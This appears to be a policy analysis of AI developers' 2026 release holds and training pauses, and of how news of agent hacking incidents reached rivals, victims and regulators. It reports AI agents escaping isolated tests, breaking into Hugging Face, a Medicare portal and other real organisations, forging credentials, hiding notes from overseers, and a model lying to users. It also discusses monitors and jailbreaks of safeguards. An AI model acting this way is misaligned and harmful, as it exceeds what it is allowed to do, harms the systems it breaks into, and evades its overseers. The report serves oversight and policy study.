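| July–August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | None known | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August for new security rules |
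| July–August | Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and riskier reinforcement learning | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems | None known | Several weeks; outside tests had resumed by 31 August with new safeguards |
| 7 August | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra's release and parts of its development | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | White House, which OpenAI informed | 25 days, until OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient; released in September |
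| After 20 September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the live internet | None known | Up to 11 days; training resumed on 1 October after security work |
| 28 September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed the company's safety standards | None known | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| 30 September | Google: Gemini 4 Argon, limited to cyber defenders | Trusted defenders first | None known | 13 days, until general release |
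| 30 November | Anthropic: pre-training of its next flagship | Stronger safeguards first | None known | At least six weeks, so until 11 January 2027 or later |

### Giving defenders a head start

In a restricted release, a developer gives selected users access to a model, or to some of its abilities, before or instead of giving everyone access. The main argument for restricting hacking abilities this way is that defenders can find and fix software flaws before attackers have a similar tool.

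OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted security workers abilities that ordinary users don't get. According to Claw Times, which relays reporting by Axios, OpenAI released one version of GPT-5.4-Cyber broadly with standard safeguards and let qualified defenders apply for a more permissive one. An OpenAI executive said this would let small organisations such as local water utilities use advanced security tools.

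Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, quotes the company as saying that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, which it planned to test on a less risky Claude Opus model. Until then, only members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations using the model to find software flaws, would have access. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of zero-days, flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. The oldest had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic offered the project up to $100 million in usage credits.

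A restricted release can reveal a company's progress to its rivals. Glasswing's members include Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so three of Anthropic's competitors could try its strongest model two months before the public got anything similar. They could use it only for defensive scanning, but their engineers would still learn roughly how good it was.

OpenAI combined the two approaches with GPT-6 Astra, releasing the model widely but restricting its strongest abilities. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target from only a general goal. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have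 seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While solving it, the model used two flaws that were previously unknown.

OpenAI first gave Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. More defenders would get access through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and everyone else would get a version trained to refuse hacking tasks. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor also watches for unauthorised actions. When it flags one, ChatGPT users may have to review the action, while a task sent through the API stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's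 most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Google gave defenders a much shorter head start. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter, reports that Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October, thirteen days after its release to trusted defenders. In Google's own tests, Argon completed all 12 simulated cyberattacks, compared with five for the previous generation. A defender who used Argon to find a flaw on the third day and needed 20 days to write and install a fix would finish ten days after general release, and would have to rely on Google's safeguards during those ten days. Google's separate programme for defenders, Fairwind, continued after the general release.

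### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* identifies the sender of the directive as the US Department of Commerce. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the directive didn't give specific details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

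Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. It says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, removing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat the test.

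Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

This is the clearest case of one developer's discovery about another's model leading to a hold. But Anthropic received the order before the details it needed to fix the problem. Anthropic doesn't say how the report reached the government, or whether Amazon had warned Anthropic directly. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers this kind of flaw. Developers may become warier of letting rivals test their models if a single report can lead to a product being taken off the market, though that threat also gives them a reason to fix flaws quickly.

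Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a preview for a small group, with general release planned for the following weeks (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). OpenAI said the government had requested the limited preview after seeing the company's plans and the models' abilities, and that the company had told officials which partners were taking part. TechSpot calls the request a directive. OpenAI may have seen little difference between a request and a directive after what had happened to Fable 5.

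### Pauses in training and testing

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored some code execution fairly quickly under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

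On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and it stopped any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's own framework required these safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability. The July pause had already delayed Astra by some weeks, so the two delays overlap and can't be added together.

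In addition to the delay, OpenAI's new monitoring takes computing power, which the company estimates at about 20% of the amount used by the model activity being monitored. A rival that skips such monitoring can spend that computing power on research instead, so a hold can still put a developer at a disadvantage after it ends. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something, and for the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem or pause the work.

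At about the same time, Anthropic paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), which reports that most of the company's reinforcement learning had since resumed. Anthropic also stopped outside evaluators' hacking tests of unreleased models. Reuters reported on 31 August that those tests had resumed after "several weeks". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three of the incidents behind the pauses to a misconfigured test environment run by a third party.

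Pausing outside tests can have the opposite effect from pausing training because, although it prevents accidents during the tests, outsiders learn less about a model's dangers. If the developer kept preparing to launch the model during the pause, it would know less about the model's safety at launch than if the tests had continued.

OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when a model in training exploited a misconfigured internet address system to reach the live internet. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース11選* (2026) summarises the account OpenAI published on 23 October. OpenAI strengthened its infrastructure and monitoring, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. It now gives frontier models in training a stored copy of web pages instead of access to the live internet. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out, and they found fewer weaknesses as the exercise went on.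 FORSMILE notes that nobody outside OpenAI has verified this.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. According to Fladgate, the model was adept at lying to users in internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to balance persistence at a task against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but the obstacle may be a security rule. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. In simulated hacking tests with tempting ways to cheat, the original model never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time. Evidently, an update can behave so much worse than the original model that it is unfit for release. OpenAI had also just launched a flagship, so it probably lost less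 by cancelling the update than it would have by cancelling the flagship.

### Government testers as a common point of contact

Several competing developers show their unreleased models to the same US office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. According to MeriTalk, CAISI's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact within the US government for testing commercial AI.

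Developers often give CAISI a version with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the underlying model can do. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI can therefore compare competing models that their developers would not show one another.

It is much less clear what CAISI may tell one developer about another. NIST says the agreements support information sharing and voluntary product improvements, but the only recipients it describes are government agencies and the developer being tested. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to the most capable models, under which a company could attach conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and disclosure.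 The order also directs agencies to share assessments of models' hacking abilities with AI developers "as appropriate", which might include assessments of competitors' models.

Agencies have a clearer mandate to pass on flaws in ordinary software than flaws in AI models. The order sets up a clearinghouse to confirm software flaws, prioritise repairs and help distribute them. If Astra found a hole in a web browser, the clearinghouse could help get the fix to hospitals and banks. But a prompt that gets past Astra's safeguards is a flaw in the AI model, and the order doesn't assign the clearinghouse to circulate such flaws among developers. Anthropic has promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks and give it the new safeguards to test, but that doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will hear about the jailbreaks.

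CAISI might be able to pass on a warning without naming its source by asking every developer to test for the same technique. But only five developers are under agreements, so the recipients might guess where the warning came from.

The testing agreements are voluntary, and the executive order says that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The order proposes that the government get access up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days. In early August, Axios reported that officials had briefed selected companies on the framework, but that companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would have access to their models.

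CAISI couldn't stop Fable 5 through a testing agreement, but the Fable 5 order shows that its parent department could use export controls. A developer could follow every voluntary procedure and still suddenly lose access to its market. After the order, CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

A common review period could also make independent companies look as if they were coordinating. Suppose one company finishes a model on 1 October and another on 11 October, and each gives the government 30 days to review its model before letting in trusted partners. They can open access on 31 October and 10 November, so the first company keeps its ten-day lead without either speaking to the other. If both companies took part, this would remove one of the usual arguments against pausing, that a company which pauses loses its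 lead.

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, also depends on developers' cooperation. Its published results are one way information reaches competitors. Meserole cites its 30 April evaluation of GPT-5.5, which anyone at Anthropic or Google could read, and in which a version of the model solved a complex simulated attack. Anthropic says that work with the British and American testers has materially improved the security of its systems. Even so, it chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before release, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. The institute had no power to require it, and the decision added to the pressure on the UK government to put the institute on a statutory footing.

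### Agreement, imitation or a shared problem

No public evidence shows that rivals agreed on any of these holds. A private agreement is possible, but it isn't needed to explain the known facts. The government's role explains the June restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and a named failure or a test result explains most of the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The restricted releases are harder to explain. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access first, Anthropic announced Glasswing 61 days later, and OpenAI then offered its permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders. Google limited Argon's first release after OpenAI had done something similar with Astra. Each company could see what its rivals had done, so some imitation is likely.

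The models were also becoming dangerous in similar ways at around the same time. Meserole points to a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. The leading models of early 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%. As head of the Forum, Meserole speaks for companies that have an interest in seeming to have expected these results. But the forecast came before the results, so it is fairly good evidence of a steady trend, although software engineering skill isn't the same as hacking skill. Companies following the same trend could reach the same problem within months of each other and choose similar safeguards.

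If a company restricted a model weaker than those already on general sale, that would help tell the explanations apart, because dangerous capabilities wouldn't explain the restriction, while imitation or a government request might. If a company released a stronger model without restrictions while its rivals restricted theirs, that would count against both imitation and agreement.

The summer's training pauses look like separate responses to similar accidents. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August and Anthropic on 31 August. If "several weeks" means at least three, Anthropic had stopped outside tests by about 10 August, before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI staff had already mentioned a slowdown at a security conference that month, so imitation is possible. But OpenAI's example may have had more influence on Anthropic's decision to announce its pause than on its decision to pause.

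OpenAI's September pause followed a specific security failure and ended after repairs, although it also began soon after the heads of the leading labs had endorsed a slower pace. OpenAI said it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests, though the timing, the day before a White House meeting with AI leaders, might suggest political pressure. No incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, and no rival is known to have delayed a training run in response.

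### What rivals released next

The next table gives examples of what competitors released in the 60 days after each hold. It leaves out Trusted Access, which is a standing programme. For Anthropic's summer pauses, the 60 days start on 30 July, when the company disclosed the incidents.

| Hold | Most likely explanation | Examples of rivals' releases within 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Similar capabilities, perhaps with some imitation | OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5 |
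| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Government order | OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | Government request | Anthropic's return of Fable 5 on 1 July |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Its own incidents | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September |
| OpenAI's summer training pause and Astra, counted from 7 August | Its own incident and safety policy | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for defenders only, on 30 September |
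| OpenAI's pause after 20 September and GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Its own incident and tests | General release of Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October; Meta's Muse Wonder on 12 October and Muse Spark Open on 15 October; Reflection's Beam on 16 October |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Similar capabilities, imitation or both | The same models from Meta and Reflection |
| Anthropic's pre-training, 30 November | Its own decision | Window open until 29 January 2027 |

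Rivals kept releasing models, though several of those releases were also restricted. Their launches don't show that they deliberately took advantage of a hold, because a company may have set its launch date months earlier. Developers also release models so often that a launch within 60 days is unsurprising, so judging whether a hold changed anything would require comparing the pace of releases after it with their usual pace.

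The choice of window can also matter. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after OpenAI launched Trusted Access, so a 60-day window would miss it. When two companies are both holding back, each may resume inside the other's window. Fable 5's return, for example, counts as a rival's release during GPT-5.6's restricted preview, even though Anthropic was only restoring a model it had launched before the preview began.

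Two of October's releases could weaken restricted access more than an ordinary launch would. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, and Reflection, an American start-up, published those of Beam, so people can run the models on their own computers. Meta approves each request to download its weights, but its licence lets people redistribute them under certain conditions. Reflection's licence is looser. Neither company can reliably withdraw its model if someone later finds a dangerous use for it. If either model could hack as well as Astra, reserving Astra's abilities for vetted defenders would achieve much less. But both companies mainly promote their models for coding and work by AI agents, and FORSMILE notes that the claims about Beam's performance are Reflection's own.

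## How news of the 2026 agent incidents reached rivals, victims and governments

Most of the summer's pauses in training and testing followed incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents also show how well developers share safety information when sharing should be fairly easy. Developers run similar hacking tests, sometimes with the same contractor, so a company that catches its agents getting out of a test can warn its rivals to check theirs. Rivals can do this at once without delaying a release, and the warning needn't reveal much beyond what went wrong.

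### Six incidents and their dates

Three of the six cases involved OpenAI. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia forced its way into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI agents got out of an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the test's answers. The third OpenAI case, along with those of Anthropic, Meta and Google, happened in hacking tests built by Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv. Irregular's test machines had internet access by mistake, and the models attacked real organisations, often taking them for part of the exercise.

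| Case (all dates 2026) | Event | Developer found out | Victim told | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Unknown for OpenAI; Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July | Unknown | 30 July |
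| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Unknown | 29 July | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | Unknown | Late July | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |
| Google, Irregular's tests | May | End of July | Date unknown | Date unknown | 18 September |

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) give exact dates for most steps. The other accounts are less detailed. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places all the Irregular incidents in May. This is consistent with Google's incident, but Anthropic's earliest case was in April, so the dates for Meta and OpenAI are uncertain.

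Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the Medicare break-in between four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's notice came on 10 September, 83 days later in Australian time. Counting from 18 June gives 84 days, but that mixes an American date with an Australian one.

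| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling the victim | Discovery to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 7–9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |
| Anthropic | 85–114 days for the earliest incident | 3 days | 6 days |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Unknown | Unknown | 6 days |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | 5–9 days |
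| Google | 57–91 days | Unknown | 49–53 days |

The ranges are needed because some dates are imprecise. Anthropic gives only the month of its first incident. For Meta and Google, the calculation assumes that Irregular told them between 27 July, when Anthropic told Irregular about the problem, and the end of July.

Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest break-in and three days to start telling the victims. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, and would probably never have known if Anthropic hadn't searched its records. It was still trying to reach the third when it published. Only Hugging Face detected the intrusion before the developer did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement but did not know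 whose agent was responsible.

The column on governments has the most gaps. Google says it notified federal authorities but gives no date. In August, The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had told regulators. They may have notified them privately.

### Signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had reason to worry about its agents two months before the Hugging Face breach. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in a shared internal system, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both at about that time. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led security staff to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level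 control of the shared system. OpenAI cut off that access, tightened its controls and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI did send one warning promptly. The agents had exploited a flaw in JFrog's software, and OpenAI told JFrog about it on 6 July, a day after discovering how far the agents had got. Security teams have long had a custom of reporting flaws to the software's maker, who fixes them. There is no such custom for telling a rival that your agents have started working together to get round their restrictions, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone considered doing so.

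OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the agents' notes or understand how much they mattered. If so, the information didn't reach the right people within the company, and no agreement between companies could have made up for that, because the Frontier Model Forum's channel can carry only what someone decides to share.

An earlier warning from OpenAI could have helped Anthropic find its own incidents sooner. Anthropic found them three days after OpenAI went public on 21 July. If OpenAI had warned other developers on 26 May and Anthropic had reacted as quickly, it would have found its April incident on 29 May, 56 days sooner. That estimate is generous, because a report of odd behaviour in training is much less alarming than a break-in at a well-known company. A warning on 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its systems, is more plausible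 and, with the same reaction time, would have led Anthropic to the incident 16 days sooner.

Once OpenAI began talking to Hugging Face about its investigation, the two companies worked out who was responsible for the attack within a day. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left behind, and got in touch again. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke those credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI system in its own evidence.

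### One contractor, four developers

Irregular could see things that none of its customers could. In Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company says that the break-ins happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A developer looking through its own tests might find one case or none, but Irregular ran the same kind of test for several developers. Even so, it learned of the problem from a customer. The news travelled like this:

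- 21 July: OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face breach.
- 23–24 July: Anthropic, prompted by that account, began a search of what came to 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations.
- 27 July: Anthropic told Irregular.
- 29 July: Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had done something similar. By its own account, Irregular told all the affected developers in late July.
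- 30 July: Anthropic published its findings and urged other labs to carry out similar reviews.
- 4 August: OpenAI published its Irregular case.
- 5 August: Meta confirmed its case, after a press report earlier that day.
- 18 September: Google confirmed its case, after questions from The Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI's blog post about one breach led Anthropic to find a fault at a shared contractor, Irregular, and eight days later Irregular told OpenAI about a second breach of its own. OpenAI (2026) adds in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that Irregular had also mentioned related incidents at other labs. No public account describes one developer privately warning another.

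Irregular was much less open with everyone else. In early August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that the company had declined to say whether the fault had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular had notified a fourth, Google, days earlier. Later that month, Irregular wrote that it had timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google did not comment publicly for several more weeks. Elsewhere, the same post referred more accurately to "some of the relevant parties". A contractor has good reason to let its customers speak first, but anyone who relied on that post would have counted three affected developers instead of four.

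It isn't clear how many victims there were. Irregular argues that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from one evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one. Anthropic says its three incidents arose in three different scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with Irregular's account. Anthropic and Google each report three victims, and OpenAI and Meta one each, which makes eight at most. The total may be lower because in one scenario Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real web address, and models from several developers attacked it. One company may therefore have been broken into by models from competing developers and heard about it from more than one of them.

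The incidents had looked like four labs losing control of four models, but Constantin sees them mainly as a problem of managing a supplier, because they shared a cause. That is a fair correction, but the models still behaved differently in ways that other developers would want to know about. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. If one lab's training makes a model more likely to stop, telling other developers only that the test machines were online would leave out the most useful information.

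### Why Google kept quiet

Google knew about Gemini's break-ins for about seven weeks before the public did. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, summarising the Journal, says Google's reasons for the delay were that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which security researchers look for flaws and report them to the organisation concerned. It told the three victims. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google thought the model's behaviour showed the importance of training AI to act responsibly.

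The comparison isn't very convincing. A company that runs a bug bounty invites people to test its systems, usually within limits it sets. None of these three had invited Gemini, which guessed a password at one and used credentials it found online at the other two.

Google's silence probably did little harm to its rivals, since Irregular had already told the affected developers and fixed the fault. The silence mattered more to people outside the industry. During those seven weeks, the heads of leading labs called for a slower pace of development and politicians argued about regulation, all without knowing that a fourth developer had had the same problem. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google didn't think the hacks required public disclosure. That doesn't settle whether it had a legal duty to tell a regulator.

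Meta also spoke only when the story was coming out anyway. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* notes that The Information had reported the breach earlier the same day. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. Two of the four developers in the Irregular case disclosed because of journalists, so counting all four disclosures as voluntary would overstate the industry's willingness to disclose.

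The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, handled a similar problem more openly than Irregular. On 28 July, while testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic with internet access deliberately switched on, it noticed that they had gone beyond the limits of the exercise. It stopped the tests, told OpenAI on 3 August and published a report that week. The report named the models, gave times and counted 19 events, whereas Irregular's post had no dates and no total. The institute also committed to an independent review. In one of its cases, OpenAI's model used a credential that another lab's agent had left in public view, so one lab's model had helped a rival's without either lab knowing.

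### Whether the Forum's channel carried a warning

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had signed its information-sharing agreement more than a year before the incidents. No public account of the incidents mentions the Forum's channel. That alone is very weak evidence that the companies didn't use it, because the Forum doesn't publish warnings or name their senders.

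Evidence that no warning was given would have to come from elsewhere, such as from a company that carried on as usual when a warning would have made it act. Some evidence of this kind exists for the weeks before 21 July. Anthropic kept running hacking tests until 23 July and says that OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its review. If Anthropic had heard in early July that a rival's agents were escaping from tests, it would very likely have started looking then. This suggests that it received either no such warning or one too vague to act on.

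The evidence for the following week is weaker. Anthropic knew by 24 July that tests at a shared contractor had gone wrong, and it published on 30 July. Between those dates, it could have used the channel to tell Google and Meta to check their own tests. There is no evidence that it did, though the two companies' accounts don't rule it out. Both say they heard from Irregular, but they were describing how they learned what their own models had done, which probably only Irregular could tell them. Anthropic could have sent a message earlier without either account mentioning it.

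Even a well-used channel would have had a gap in this case, because Irregular and the UK institute, which knew most about what had happened in their tests, aren't members. Each had to contact the developers one at a time. The agreement clearly covers information about an agent's ability to act autonomously, but it's doubtful whether it covers a contractor's misconfigured machine. In August, Irregular called for clearer ways to coordinate between organisations and share evidence, including a framework, agreed in advance, for sharing records of what models did. OpenAI said that it would bring together government institutes, independent evaluators and other labs to improve testing practices. Both statements suggest that the existing arrangements hadn't worked well.

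The number of incidents is likely to be a problem for any such arrangement. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents overstepped limits that independent evaluators would consider acceptable. Nobody at a rival company could read that many warnings, so someone would have to pick out the few that others can act on. In May, OpenAI's staff had trouble doing that even with their own agents.

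### The notice that went to a general inbox

The public learned of the Medicare break-in 97 days after it happened. OpenAI didn't know about it for up to 54 of those days. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. At least another 29 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. The news then took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and five more to reach the public.

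OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 am on 10 September to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The email said that a model had identified a "security vulnerability", and it offered the agency a briefing. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and began testing the claim after the weekend. Australia's AI Safety Institute and cyber security coordinator also had to wait the nine days.

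The government was responsible for much of that delay, but OpenAI contributed to it through its choice of address and wording. Its email read like a report of a vulnerability for a technician to check. A minister would probably have heard sooner if the email had said that a company's AI agent had broken into a government system in June. The documents also show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

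The harm appears to have been small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that at that stage nobody was believed to have accessed personal information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the material the agent had seen included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese still complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government. OpenAI has not publicly explained why it took 29 days. A team sorting through billions of runs would have had many cases to rank and could easily have put a minor one far down the list.

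### What the law required

Frontier AI laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) set rules for reporting serious AI incidents to an authority, as does the European Union's AI Act. The EU Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice spells out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

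| Rule | In force | Who receives the report | Deadline | What other developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Since January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to an authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An annual summary, anonymised and aggregated, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Whatever the office puts in its annual report |
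| EU code of practice | Since August 2025 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Nothing specified |

SB 53 probably didn't cover any of the six incidents. Most of its categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. One category requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach comes closest to fitting this category, because OpenAI's agents hid messages to one another and forged credentials in a test meant to measure hacking, not escape. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to complete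 their assigned task and that the damage was limited. In the Irregular cases, the models mostly used an open connection and had no controls to get round.

If the breach qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it to California. Outsiders can't find out whether the company did so, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend improvements to the state's AI safety laws within two months. The group could propose adding break-ins at outside organisations to the list, even when no one is hurt.

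The EU code fits these incidents better, because it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. Its five-day deadline would have given OpenAI from 20 July until 25 July to report, and Anthropic until 29 July, one day before its public disclosure. But the AI Act's duties are tied to models that a company puts on the European market, and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers commercially, played a smaller part. The developers haven't said whether they reported to the AI Office.

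If all three rules had applied to the Medicare case and the clock had started on 12 August, reports would have been due in New York by 15 August, in the EU by 17 August and in California by 27 August. OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed all three deadlines. Even if OpenAI had reported to all three regulators on time, Australia might still not have been told about its portal, because none of the rules requires a developer to notify the organisation that its model broke into. Other laws on data breaches or computer misuse may fill some of that gap, and the Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

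The rules help rival developers even less. California's first summary can't appear before 2027, at least eight months after Claude's first break-in. Because there are so few frontier developers, the state may also have to leave out most of the detail to keep them anonymous. By contrast, a public post in July led Anthropic to find its own incidents in three days.

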